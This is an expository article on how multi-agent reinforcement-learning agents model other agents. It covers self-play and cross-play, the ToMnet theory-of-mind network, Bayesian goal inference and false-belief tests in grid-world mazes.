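# How reinforcement-learning agents model and learn from other agents

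## Agents that share a world with other agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. These worlds are mostly small simulations, such as grids with walls and fruit, cramped kitchens and laser-tag arenas. Researchers have trained agents to predict what another agent will do, to play well with strangers and to copy an expert they are watching. Much of this work comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which built a theory-of-mind network that forecasts other agents' behaviour (2018), the Melting Pot test suite for agents among unfamiliar co-players (2021) and an agent that improves by following an expert (2022). People are harder to model than grid-world agents because they have their own aims and beliefs and change their plans in response to what a system does. The common question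 in this work is how far the trained abilities extend to people.

### Reward, policy and memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. After several hundred steps, the episode ends and the world resets. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, turns what the agent has observed into probabilities for its next action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

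The running example is a field of grid cells with hedges and a few berry patches, where an agent, the watcher, earns a point for each berry it eats. The watcher sees only the cells near it, which researchers call partial observability. A policy that used only the current view could not deliberately return to a patch it passed twenty steps ago. A recurrent network can retain this information in a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates with each observation: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. The weights inside $f$ stay fixed after training, but $h_t$ keeps changing, so a trained agent can still pick up facts about the episode it is in.

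### A second agent in the field

Now another agent, the walker, enters the field. Researchers usually describe such a world as a partially observable Markov game, which *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) sets out in a standard form. The game has a set of states and $N$ players, and an observation function gives each player its own partial view of the state. All players act at once. A transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the players' joint action, and each player then receives an individual reward. A policy assigns probabilities to a player's next action based on that player's own history of observations and actions. Because rewards are individual, the same formalism covers a watcher and walker who compete for berries, share every point, or have partly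 common interests.

From the watcher's side, the walker is part of the environment. If the walker has history $h_2$ and policy $\pi_2$, the world that the watcher faces is

$$P(s' \mid s, h_2, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

The physics, $T$, never changes, but a change in $\pi_2$ changes the left-hand side. Suppose the walker used to leave a few berries on each patch, which let the patch regrow, but further training teaches it to strip patches bare. The watcher used to earn a high reward by arriving late, and now it earns nothing that way.

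*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with independent learning, the simplest method, in which each agent treats all the others as part of its environment. The environment changes while the agent is learning about it, so many algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one, but this leaves the question of which agents to train against.

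### Partners who trained together

Agents that share a world with other agents commonly learn through self-play, in which they play with copies of themselves or with others from the same training group. Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) offers a reason why cooperative games are different. In a zero-sum game, training keeps rewarding each agent for exploiting its opponent, which forces both into new situations. Cooperating agents have no such pressure once they find a way of playing that works. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that their policies adapt to one another and that all their training experience comes from playing with these adapted partners.

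In the berry field, one pair might settle on the watcher taking the north patch and the walker the south, while another pair, trained from a different random start, might settle on the reverse. Either arrangement works, but if the pairs swap partners, both agents in each new pair go to the same patch. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler case, where two players must pick the same card out of five without talking. One pair learns to always pick green, and another learns to always pick purple.

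Researchers measure the damage with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. For two players and two runs, A and B, the score is $(R_{AB} + R_{BA})/2$, where $R_{AB}$ is the expected return when the first player comes from run A and the second from run B, and $R_{BA}$ is the expected return with the runs swapped. Lanctot and colleagues had made much the same comparison in 2017 under the name joint-policy correlation. On one small laser-tag map, agents lost 34.2% of their reward when playing with partners from another run. The researchers found no comparable problem in a game of gathering apples or in one where both players only had to reach their destinations, so the overfitting depends a good deal on how closely the players must react to each other. It also grew worse as the players saw less of the map.

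One remedy, other-play, trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of itself, so that labels such as "green" and "north" have no fixed meaning and arbitrary conventions cannot form. Benintendi and colleagues show its limit in the card game, where players without these conventions have nothing left to coordinate on and need some signal from within the episode. Their own method lets each agent see where its partner's network is directing its attention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which introduced the technique, separates the problem it addresses from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent models its partner by learning the partner's policy or abilities during the interaction.

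### What another agent's behaviour is good for

The watcher sees the walker cross the field and head straight for a gap in the northern hedge. It can predict that the walker will go through the gap and that any berries beyond it will soon be gone. An observer that never acts could make the same prediction, but the watcher can also respond, by racing for the gap or by turning south to a patch without competition. It can also learn about the world from the walker's path. The hedge hides everything to the north, but an agent that walks so directly probably knows of food there, so its path is evidence of berries that the watcher has never seen.

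An agent can correctly predict what another agent will do even when that behaviour is a poor guide to how it should respond or what the world is like. Suppose the watcher passed the northern patch ten steps ago and found it bare. The watcher should still predict that the walker will go north, since the walker has not seen the bare patch. But the walker's path is no longer evidence of berries, and following it would be a mistake. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, distinguish predicting an agent from imitating it because the observed agent may know less than the observer. They add that the observer need not be able to carry out the behaviour it predicts.

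Some tasks consist mostly of learning about the world through a partner. Benintendi and colleagues test their agents on one layout of the cooking game OvercookedV2 in which only one of two cooks sees the recipe. The other has to work out the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

### Agent models, and reactions that look like them

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines an agent model as a function that takes in part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, style of play or goal. In an explicit model, this function is a separate module. For example, if one agent is watching another walk toward a gap, the module might take in the walker's past steps and output a 90% chance that it goes through. Another part of the system then uses that prediction to choose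 an action. In an implicit model, information about the walker is stored in the part of the watcher that chooses its actions, for instance in its hidden state. This information affects what the watcher does but is never output as a separate prediction.

Albrecht and Stone see merits in both explicit and implicit models. People can inspect an explicit model, and different planners can use it. An implicit model merges modelling with planning and may gain from the overlap. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) favours implicit models for a practical reason. When a system models the opponent separately from the world, it is not always clear how to use the predictions robustly in policy learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses "implicit modelling" differently, for methods in which a central evaluator sees every agent's actions during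 training and the trained agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to a new opponent. Below, "implicit model" means information about a particular co-player that an agent gathers and holds in its own memory.

A fixed reaction can look like a model of another agent. Suppose two agents, a watcher and a walker, share a grid with berries, and the watcher turns south whenever the walker stands within three cells of the northern gap. An onlooker might think the watcher foresees where the walker will go to eat, but it would also turn south for a walker that never eats berries. To test for this, an experimenter can put two walkers whose past behavior differed in the same spot. A watcher that models them can treat them differently, while one with a fixed reaction to what it currently sees cannot. The distinction is less sharp than this test suggests, because a trained recurrent network is itself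 a fixed function of its history. It depends on whether the remembered information is about the walker and carries over to situations in which the watcher has not met that walker before.

Meta-learning is the usual way to prepare an agent to model a stranger from a few steps. The network trains on many different agents so that it can later adapt to a new one without changing its weights. Suppose half the agents in training prefer blackberries and half prefer raspberries, and at a certain fork the blackberry-lovers turn left 90% of the time and the others 30%. Before a new agent moves, the best estimate of the probability that it prefers blackberries is 50%. After one left turn it is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)$, or 75%, and after two it is 90%. The network learns to approximate these probabilities from its prediction errors during training, without being given them. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe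 their network in similar terms. They say its weights encode general expectations about agents, and a vector it computes from one agent's behaviour encodes what is particular to that agent.

Reward alone can produce something similar. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a recurrent agent in Overcooked-AI, a kitchen game in which two cooks share one reward for the soups they deliver. Each episode paired the agent with a partner that had its own speeds at preparing ingredients and at serving. The agent could not observe these speeds directly, but it could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. The researchers also trained a network without memory and a recurrent network that had only one training partner. The agent trained with varied partners outperformed both across five kitchen layouts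 when paired with partners it had not met in training, though two of the individual speed settings had occurred in training. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the work and soup production recovered. In a version where the agent could not see its partner at all, it still averaged 9.43 soups an episode, compared with 5.8 for the network trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the network without memory.

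The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the partner's speed from the memory's hidden state. (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes to look for predictions about surrounding vehicles inside driving policies.) At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as play went on and was highest for the agent that had trained with many partners. It also rose for the single-partner agent, which had no reason to tell partners apart. A recurrent memory apparently records some facts about other agents even when those facts aren't useful. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) repeats the general caution that probe accuracy does not by itself identify the mechanism a network uses. The way this agent reassigned the work after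 the swap is better evidence that it used what it knew.

Probes did worst on an agent that met the full range of partners but could not influence them. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge when the agent has a use for them. They tested only one cooperative game and did not study whether an agent represents how its partner sees it.

### A yardstick for modelling a strategic actor

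A partner's speed is a thin thing to know about someone. To model the walker as a strategic actor, the watcher would have to represent four things:

1. The walker's aims. It is after berries, and will look for another way round if a hedge blocks the gap.
2. The walker's beliefs. It expects a full patch in the north, even if the watcher knows that the patch is bare.
3. The walker's reaction to the watcher. If the watcher starts north, the walker will speed up, or give way.
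4. The walker's model of the watcher. It expects the watcher to go south, and for that reason it is in no hurry.

This working criterion draws on several lines of research that Albrecht and Stone cover separately in their survey. It is less demanding than what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which concerns the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world.

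The survey separates methods that predict actions in given situations from plan recognition, which infers the goals behind those actions. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it, from which we infer that the person is hungry and wants something to eat. They call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind. Beliefs also matter because agents that see only part of their world act on private observations, so two agents with the same goal will behave differently.

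Much of the older work does not model how an observed agent reacts to the observer. Most plan-recognition methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey are "keyhole" methods, which assume that the observed agent is unaware of the observer. The survey also lists changing behaviour as an open problem, especially pressing when agents interact with humans. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which learners fail because they ignore each other's reactions. One player chooses a number $x$ and earns $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. If each player adjusts its own number as though the other's were fixed, the pair circles the equilibrium at zero and never reaches it.

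The walker's model of the watcher is an example of what the survey calls recursive reasoning, "I believe that you believe that I believe". One such framework distinguishes sub-intentional models, which map an agent's history to its actions, from intentional models, which attribute beliefs to the agent, including beliefs about the modeling agent. The recursion need not go deep. Albrecht and Stone cite a model fitted to a large body of human play in which people reasoned 1.5 levels deep on average, and experiments with artificial agents in which going beyond two levels brought no significant benefit.

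A watcher could learn that walkers speed up when approached without understanding what they expect. But it would need some understanding of the walker's expectations to predict that a feint to the south will work once or twice and then stop working. A walker with a fixed, memoryless policy has no expectations, so an experiment can test for this understanding only if the co-players form expectations.

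## How a theory-of-mind network predicts behaviour

ToMnet, the theory-of-mind network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind, only predicts behaviour, whereas the watcher in the berry field both predicts the walker and eats berries. ToMnet observes one agent at a time as it moves through a small maze. The agent is alone there and cannot respond to ToMnet, so ToMnet could at most learn about the agent's aims and beliefs. It could not learn how the agent reacts to an observer or what the agent expects the observer to do.

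### Three networks in a row

Each maze is an 11 by 11 grid with walls and a few coloured objects. At every step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. The observer sees the whole grid and every action, while some agents see only the cells around them. The observer has to predict the agent's next action from recordings of the agent in past mazes, the agent's steps so far in the current maze, and the present state of that maze. It is not given the agent's reward function, the agent's policy or any label that identifies the agent.

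The first part of ToMnet, the character net, deals with the past mazes. A neural network $f_\theta$ turns each recorded episode $\tau_{ij}$ (agent $i$ in maze $j$) into a short vector, and the character net adds the vectors up:

$$e_{\text{char},i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij}).$$

The sum, called the character embedding, consists of two to eight numbers in most of the experiments. It should differ between an agent that keeps heading for the pink object and one that keeps heading for the blue.

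The mental state net deals with the current maze, $k$. It takes the steps up to the present moment $t$, together with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental},i} = g_\phi\big(\tau_{ik}^{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char},i}\big).$$

The network needs the character embedding because the same few steps can mean different things for different agents. An agent walking straight to the left may be searching if it can see, while a blind agent may keep walking until a wall blocks it.

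Finally, the prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state $x_t$ and makes three forecasts. One is a probability for each possible next action, $\hat\pi(a \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$. Another is the probability that the agent will have eaten each object by the end of the episode. The last is a map of where the agent will spend its time, known as a successor representation:

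$$M_\gamma(c) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, v_{t+k}(c)}{\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}}.$$

Here $v_{t+k}(c)$ is 1 if the agent stands on cell $c$ at step $t+k$ and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the last step, and the denominator makes the map sum to 1. ToMnet predicts a separate map for each of three discount factors, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The map for 0.5 covers the next step or two, while the map for 0.99 covers most of the remaining route.

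The researchers trained all three networks together. For the next action, the loss is $-\log\hat\pi(a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action the agent took. The loss is 0.69 if the predicted probability of that action was 50%, and 3.0 if it was 5%. The other forecasts have similar losses with equal weight. All the training targets come from the recordings, so nobody has to label an agent's goals.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the trained weights a general theory of mind and the embeddings an agent-specific one. They compare these to a prior and a posterior in Bayesian statistics, which are what one expects before and after seeing the evidence. When there are no recorded episodes of an agent, its character embedding is zero, and the network predicts the agent's behaviour from the weights and the current maze.

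### How much one action reveals

The comparison with Bayesian statistics is almost literal in the simplest experiment, where the agents ignore the maze. The researchers gave each agent fixed probabilities for its five actions, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how lopsided the sets are. With $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly every agent repeats one action almost all the time. With $\alpha = 3$, most agents mix all five. The researchers call agents that share a value of $\alpha$ a species.

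Suppose an observer knows $\alpha$ and has seen $N$ actions, of which $n_a$ were action $a$. The correct probability that the agent's next action will be $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \text{observations}) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

Before any observation, the probability that the agent goes left is 0.20 in both species. After the agent goes left once, the probability that it goes left next time rises to $1.01/1.05$, or about 0.96, if $\alpha = 0.01$, but only to $4/16$, or 0.25, if $\alpha = 3$. Even five steps left in a row raise it only to 0.40 in the $\alpha = 3$ species.

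ToMnet learns to match this formula's predictions by minimising its loss, though it is never given the formula or the value of $\alpha$. In the training examples from the $\alpha = 0.01$ species where the observer has seen one step left, the agent goes left again about 96% of the time. If the network outputs probabilities $q(a)$ for these examples, its average loss is $-\sum_a P(a \mid \text{observations}) \log q(a)$, which is smallest when $q(a)$ equals $P(a \mid \text{observations})$ for every action. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian prediction. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate network on 1,000 agents from each species, with up to ten observed actions per agent, and its predictions closely followed the exact calculation. They note that this is unsurprising given what was already known about meta-learning.

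In a mixed population, the observer also has to infer the agent's species. If half the agents have $\alpha = 0.01$ and half have $\alpha = 3$, a first step left is equally likely from either species, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The probability of another step left is then 0.61, midway between 0.96 for the first species and 0.25 for the second. If the agent does go left again, the odds that it has $\alpha = 0.01$ rise to nearly four to one. If it does anything else, there is a 95% chance that it has $\alpha = 3$. ToMnet learned to make this kind of two-level inference when trained on a mixture of the two species, with no change to its design.

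### What an agent is after

In the next experiments, the agents sought rewards. Each maze held four objects, and eating any of them ended the episode. The researchers drew each agent's rewards so that one object carried almost all of the reward. Each move brought a penalty of 0.01, and each bump into a wall a penalty of 0.05. The agents saw the whole maze and planned with value iteration, an algorithm that works out the best action from every cell, so they always took an optimal route.

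Given one complete episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that broadly matched what the agent then did. It could also predict behaviour from single snapshots (one state and one action) from up to ten past mazes, and more snapshots gave better predictions. With none, ToMnet still did better than chance because some behaviour is common to the whole population. Agents move out of corners, for instance, and an agent shut in with one object will eat that object whatever it prefers, because wandering reduces its reward.

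The researchers then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for 20% of the agents, so these agents went for the closest object. An agent that eats the nearest object may be saving steps, or its favourite may happen to be nearby. If every favourite is equally likely to be the nearest, a step-saving agent eats the nearest object every time and an ordinary one does so a quarter of the time. Seeing an agent eat the nearest object therefore raises the chance that it is a step-saver from 20% to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25)$, which is 50%. An agent that crosses the maze for a distant object is certainly not saving steps. ToMnet's predictions followed this pattern. After seeing an agent walk a long way to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. After seeing an agent walk a short way to the green one, it mostly predicted that the agent would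 eat something close by.

### Agents that learned their own habits

Agents trained by reinforcement learning are harder to predict than agents that plan perfectly, because training leaves quirks in their behaviour. The paper tested the network on three species of these trained agents, all of which earned the most reward by first reaching a subgoal and then eating a preferred object. The first species was blind and remembered only its own past actions and rewards. The second saw a 5 by 5 window around itself but had no memory. The third had both the window and a memory, which also made it suitable for the paper's later false-belief tests.

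ToMnet trained on recordings of 120 agents and made predictions about 120 others. It told the species apart from a few past episodes without any label. For a blind agent it predicted a straight walk to the nearest wall and then a turn, for a sighted agent without memory a tendency to eat whatever it came across, and for one with memory a search for the subgoal. The researchers also trained versions of ToMnet with parts missing. These are the losses on the 120 new agents, where lower is better:

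| Parts in use | Next action | Object eaten | Future locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The full network typically gave the agent's true next action a probability of about 48%, compared with 33% for the prediction net alone. Most of the gain in predicting the object comes from the character net, as one would expect, since a favourite object is a lasting trait. When the researchers gave the full network a different agent's character embedding, its action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 it would get by assigning all five actions equal probability. The network was therefore relying heavily on the character embedding.

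The test on 120 new agents was narrower than it sounds. Each set of 120 came from only 30 separately trained networks. The researchers turned each network into four agents by swapping its colour inputs, so that a network that liked blue would behave as though it liked pink. The new agents also belonged to the same three species as the agents ToMnet was trained on, and had learned with the same algorithm in the same sort of maze, from a different random start.

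At first the researchers could not see any structure in the eight-number character embeddings. They then added a variational information bottleneck, which penalises the network for storing information. The character net now outputs a bell-shaped distribution $q$ over vectors instead of a fixed vector, and the loss includes a penalty $\beta D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ that grows as $q$ moves away from a standard distribution $p$. They changed the mental state net in the same way. Storing a fact about an agent now lowers the loss only if the fact improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. With this change, two of the eight numbers came to encode the species, two encoded the favourite object, and four went unused. For blind agents, which cannot show a preference, the numbers for the favourite object stayed at their default.

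The embeddings also split the sighted, memoryless agents into two clusters that the researchers had not known about. By comparing ToMnet's predictions for the clusters, they found that one group explored its maze clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The agents had learned the old method of getting around a maze by following a wall, some keeping it on their left and some on their right.

### The alternative is to assume a planner

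Researchers were inferring goals from behaviour well before ToMnet, and they usually began by assuming that the agent plans. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. Bayesian theory of mind extends the idea to beliefs:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{beliefs, desires})\; P(\text{beliefs, desires}).$$

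Mao and colleagues describe the best-known experiment of this type, in which an observer watches from above as an agent walks across a campus to get lunch. Food trucks can park in two opposite corners, and the agent cannot see both at once. The observer has to infer from a single path which trucks the agent likes and where it believed they were. If the agent walks past one truck until it can see the other parking space and then comes back, it was presumably hoping for a truck that was not there.

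Computing $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{beliefs, desires})$ requires a model of how agents choose actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple one for pedestrians, in which a walker at point $u$ with goal $g$ steps to the neighbouring point $v$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\text{dist}(g,v))$. Suppose the berry-field walker is in a corridor, four steps from the north patch and six from the south, and $\beta = 1$. A step north would leave it three steps from the north patch, and a step south would leave it five away. If it wants the north patch, it steps north with probability $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, or 88%. If it wants the south patch, it steps north with probability 12%. An observer who initially thinks both goals are equally likely would be 88% sure that the walker wants the north patch after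 seeing one step north, and 98% sure after two.

The observer learned quickly from very little evidence, without training data, because someone had already specified the map, the possible goals and the way walkers move. Real behaviour often violates such assumptions. Mao and colleagues note that people have limited information, mental capacity and time, and that existing planner models do not properly account for this. The wall-following agents, for example, keep their left hand on the wall rather than plan a route to a goal, so a method that explains their paths by goals uses the wrong kind of explanation. ToMnet could learn this habit because it was not built on the assumption that agents plan. Once trained, it also predicts quickly, in a single pass through the network, whereas the classical algorithms need heavy computation for each new agent.

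ToMnet needs a lot of training data. Mao and colleagues report an objection by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that it needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The training details in the original paper give the same total, as 2 million batches of 16 examples. The comparison is a bit harsh, because a network with random weights starts with less than an infant does and simulated examples are very easy to produce. Recordings of people are harder to obtain, though, and few data sets would show the same person in many comparable situations.

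A learned observer's predictions also depend on the population it was trained on. After one step left by an $\alpha = 3$ agent, a ToMnet trained on the $\alpha = 0.01$ species will give a 96% probability to another step left, although such agents go left again only a quarter of the time. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this kind of loss of accuracy when they tested networks on a species other than the one they had trained on. A Bayesian model can be equally wrong about a population, but its assumptions are written out, so a user can find and change them. Language models may also reduce the work of writing them out. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, lists AutoToM (2025), which uses language models to automate Bayesian inference about goals, including the search for a suitable model of the agent.

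### Later versions

An early offshoot, *Theory of Machine Networks* (Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez, 2018), applied a simplified ToMnet to cars in a racing simulator instead of agents. Given ten seconds of a car's throttle, brake and steering inputs and the movements that followed, the network had to predict how the car would move next. Its mean squared error was 0.004 on the 42 cars it was trained on and 0.008 on 12 new ones. The method evidently works for anything with stable traits and a changing internal state, whether or not it has a mind, so good predictions alone are weak evidence that a network attributes mental states to what it observes.

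In *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025), the observer is one of two cooks in Overcooked-AI and has to rely on its own partial view. Because a teammate's behaviour depends on whom it is working with, the network also takes the observer's own reward weights as an input. It averages the episode vectors, where ToMnet sums them, so that the number of past episodes can vary. The drawback is clear in the Dirichlet example, where ten steps to the left should count for more than one, but the average of ten identical vectors is the same as one of them.

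The training data came from agents with seven reward profiles, including a cook, a server and one that only follows its partner. The researchers recorded 1,000 games for each of the 21 pairings. The network needed only about 40 steps from one past game and the last ten steps of the current game to reach its peak accuracy at predicting the next action. With four past games, it identified a teammate's profile almost with certainty from the start. Without any, its confidence in the right profile grew during play but on average never passed 0.89. A planner that used the network's embeddings and had past games of the teammate scored 23.5 points an episode, compared with 14.2 for a planner given only its own profile (each soup was worth 20 points). This advantage disappeared when there were no past games.

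Sequeira and colleagues also found that the network depended on its training data in another way. In games without past recordings, the network built its character embedding from the first 100 steps of the current game. Performance unexpectedly fell when the researchers replaced old steps with newer ones as play went on. They thought this was probably because every past game in training had covered steps 1 to 100, so the network had never learned to infer character from the later part of a game.

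They say their planner, which forecasts the whole team's moves, allows for nested beliefs about how teammates model each other, but their experiments do not measure this. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that a small network trained only on first-order theory of mind (what someone thinks) can generalise to higher orders, where beliefs are nested (what someone thinks another person thinks). *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* has a more modest aim. It trains its network to predict named intentions, such as picking up an onion, and uses these predictions to guide the choice of policy.

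Other successors kept the network as an outside observer but gave it a larger world to observe. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *HiVAE*, simulated 100 pedestrians on a map of a real campus with 3,185 points, any of which could be the destination. They scored predictions with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for a confident wrong one. With a quarter of the walk visible, their network scored 0.10, compared with 0.86 for ToMnet and 0.96 for a Bayesian model. These results are preliminary and call for caution, because the same 100 pedestrians appear in training and testing, and all of them take the shortest path. Strangely, the score also hardly changes between a quarter of the walk and 95% of it (0.104 and 0.102), although the network is supposed to base its predictions on the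 walk. The researchers acknowledge that nothing ties the network's internal layers, which they named after beliefs, desires and intentions, to actual mental states.

The same group's later system, BDIBottleneck, enforces that tie. It has one output for how much a pedestrian likes each of 24 places and another for which places the pedestrian believes are open. The part that predicts the destination receives only these outputs and an encoding of the current walk. During training, the simulator provides the true likes and beliefs. Doering and colleagues compared BDIBottleneck with the Bayesian model from the corridor example. Halfway through a walk, BDIBottleneck predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time for pedestrians it had trained on, and the Bayesian model 34.8%. For new pedestrians, BDIBottleneck was right 36.1% of the time and the Bayesian model 40.4%. By the end of the walk,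 accuracy for familiar pedestrians was 93.1% for the Bayesian model and 55.6% for BDIBottleneck. The simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as the Bayesian model assumes, so this setting is about as favourable to that model as possible.

BDIBottleneck predicted more accurately than other neural networks when pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training. At the halfway point, it was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a network without the explicit outputs, which was more like ToMnet, and 28.5% for one that trained on the true likes and beliefs but could bypass them. The explicit outputs also let a user change a pedestrian's inferred desires and see what the network then predicts. When the researchers replaced the inferred likes with a pure preference for one type of place, such as somewhere to eat, the predicted probability for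 places of that type rose by about 34 percentage points. But when they gave the simulated pedestrian the same altered likes and let it choose again, its choice matched the network's top prediction in only 9% to 22% of cases, depending on the setting.

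## Whether the networks represent what others believe

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an observer tracks beliefs. As long as the walker in the berry field is right about where the berries are, an observer can predict its path from the map alone. Predictions based on the map and on the walker's beliefs differ only when the walker is wrong, as when it heads for a patch it doesn't know has gone bare.

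Psychologists use a scene of this kind, the Sally-Anne test, with young children. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a doll called Sally hides a marble and leaves the room, and a second doll, Anne, takes it from its hiding place. The child, who has seen everything, has to work out where Sally thinks the marble is when she returns. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief picks the old hiding place. Infants and apes can hardly answer this question, so experimenters measure where they look in anticipation, or whether they are surprised by where someone goes. Rabinowitz and colleagues took the same approach with ToMnet, because its basic version predicts behaviour and has no output for beliefs.

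### The test in a maze

The test uses the mazes with a subgoal and the agents with a memory and a 5 by 5 window, which reaches two cells in every direction. When an agent steps on the subgoal, there is a 10% chance that the four other objects instantly swap places. If the swap happens entirely outside the window, the agent's memory and next action are the same as they would have been without it, so the agent still acts on the old layout. The agents had trained with these swaps, so they corrected their course later.

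The researchers first built a scene by hand. The agent sees its favourite, a blue object, but has to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. If nothing has moved, its best action is then to turn left and go back. The researchers forced the agent along the outward path and measured how much a swap reduced its probability of turning back:

$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(\text{left} \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap})} \times 100\%.$$

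A swap made the agents much less likely to turn back when the old location was at most two cells away, but had no effect when the researchers lengthened the path so that the location was out of view. ToMnet saw the whole maze, including every swap, and still predicted that agents would carry on as before when they could not see the swap.

The researchers then checked this in ordinary mazes. They ran the agents until they reached the subgoal, kept the episodes in which an agent had passed its favourite object, and compared its next-action probabilities with a swap ($p$) and without one ($q$). Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

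$$D_{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 0.69 if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap at all. A shift from 90% left and 10% right to the reverse gives 0.37. The agents often responded to swaps inside their window and did not respond to swaps outside it. ToMnet's predictions also changed more for nearby swaps than for distant ones, but the effect declined gradually, without a sharp drop at the edge of the window, so ToMnet predicted that agents would respond somewhat to swaps they could not see. It also correctly predicted that an unseen swap would alter the agent's route later.

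In a further experiment, the population included agents with different fields of view, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each one could see. The pattern became more pronounced. The researchers also trained ToMnet on recordings of the same agents in mazes where no swaps ever happened. They were most surprised that its predictions in the swap test were qualitatively the same as before. They think an observer can learn that agents act on their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the world just by watching competent agents that see only part of it, and they do not credit ToMnet's design for the result.

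### Beliefs as an output

To train ToMnet to predict beliefs directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output during training. At every step, the agent assigned probabilities to 122 possibilities for each of the five objects (including the subgoal): the 121 cells of the maze, and the object being gone. ToMnet then learned to predict these probabilities from the agent's behaviour. If $b_k(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to possibility $s$ for object $k$, and $\hat b_k(s)$ is ToMnet's prediction, the loss for that object is $-\sum_s b_k(s) \log \hat b_k(s)$.

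ToMnet predicted that an agent's report would change after a swap the agent could see and stay the same after one it couldn't. It also predicted that agents with wider views would update their reports after more distant swaps, though again without a sharp limit on the distance. Its character embeddings clearly separated blind agents from those with a 3 by 3 view, but hardly distinguished agents with 7 by 7 views from those with 9 by 9 views, perhaps because they behave similarly.

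This version predicts what an agent would report if asked where the objects are. The report and the agent's policy both draw on its memory, but the researchers point out that the report has no causal effect on the policy. An agent could therefore, in principle, report one location and walk to another.

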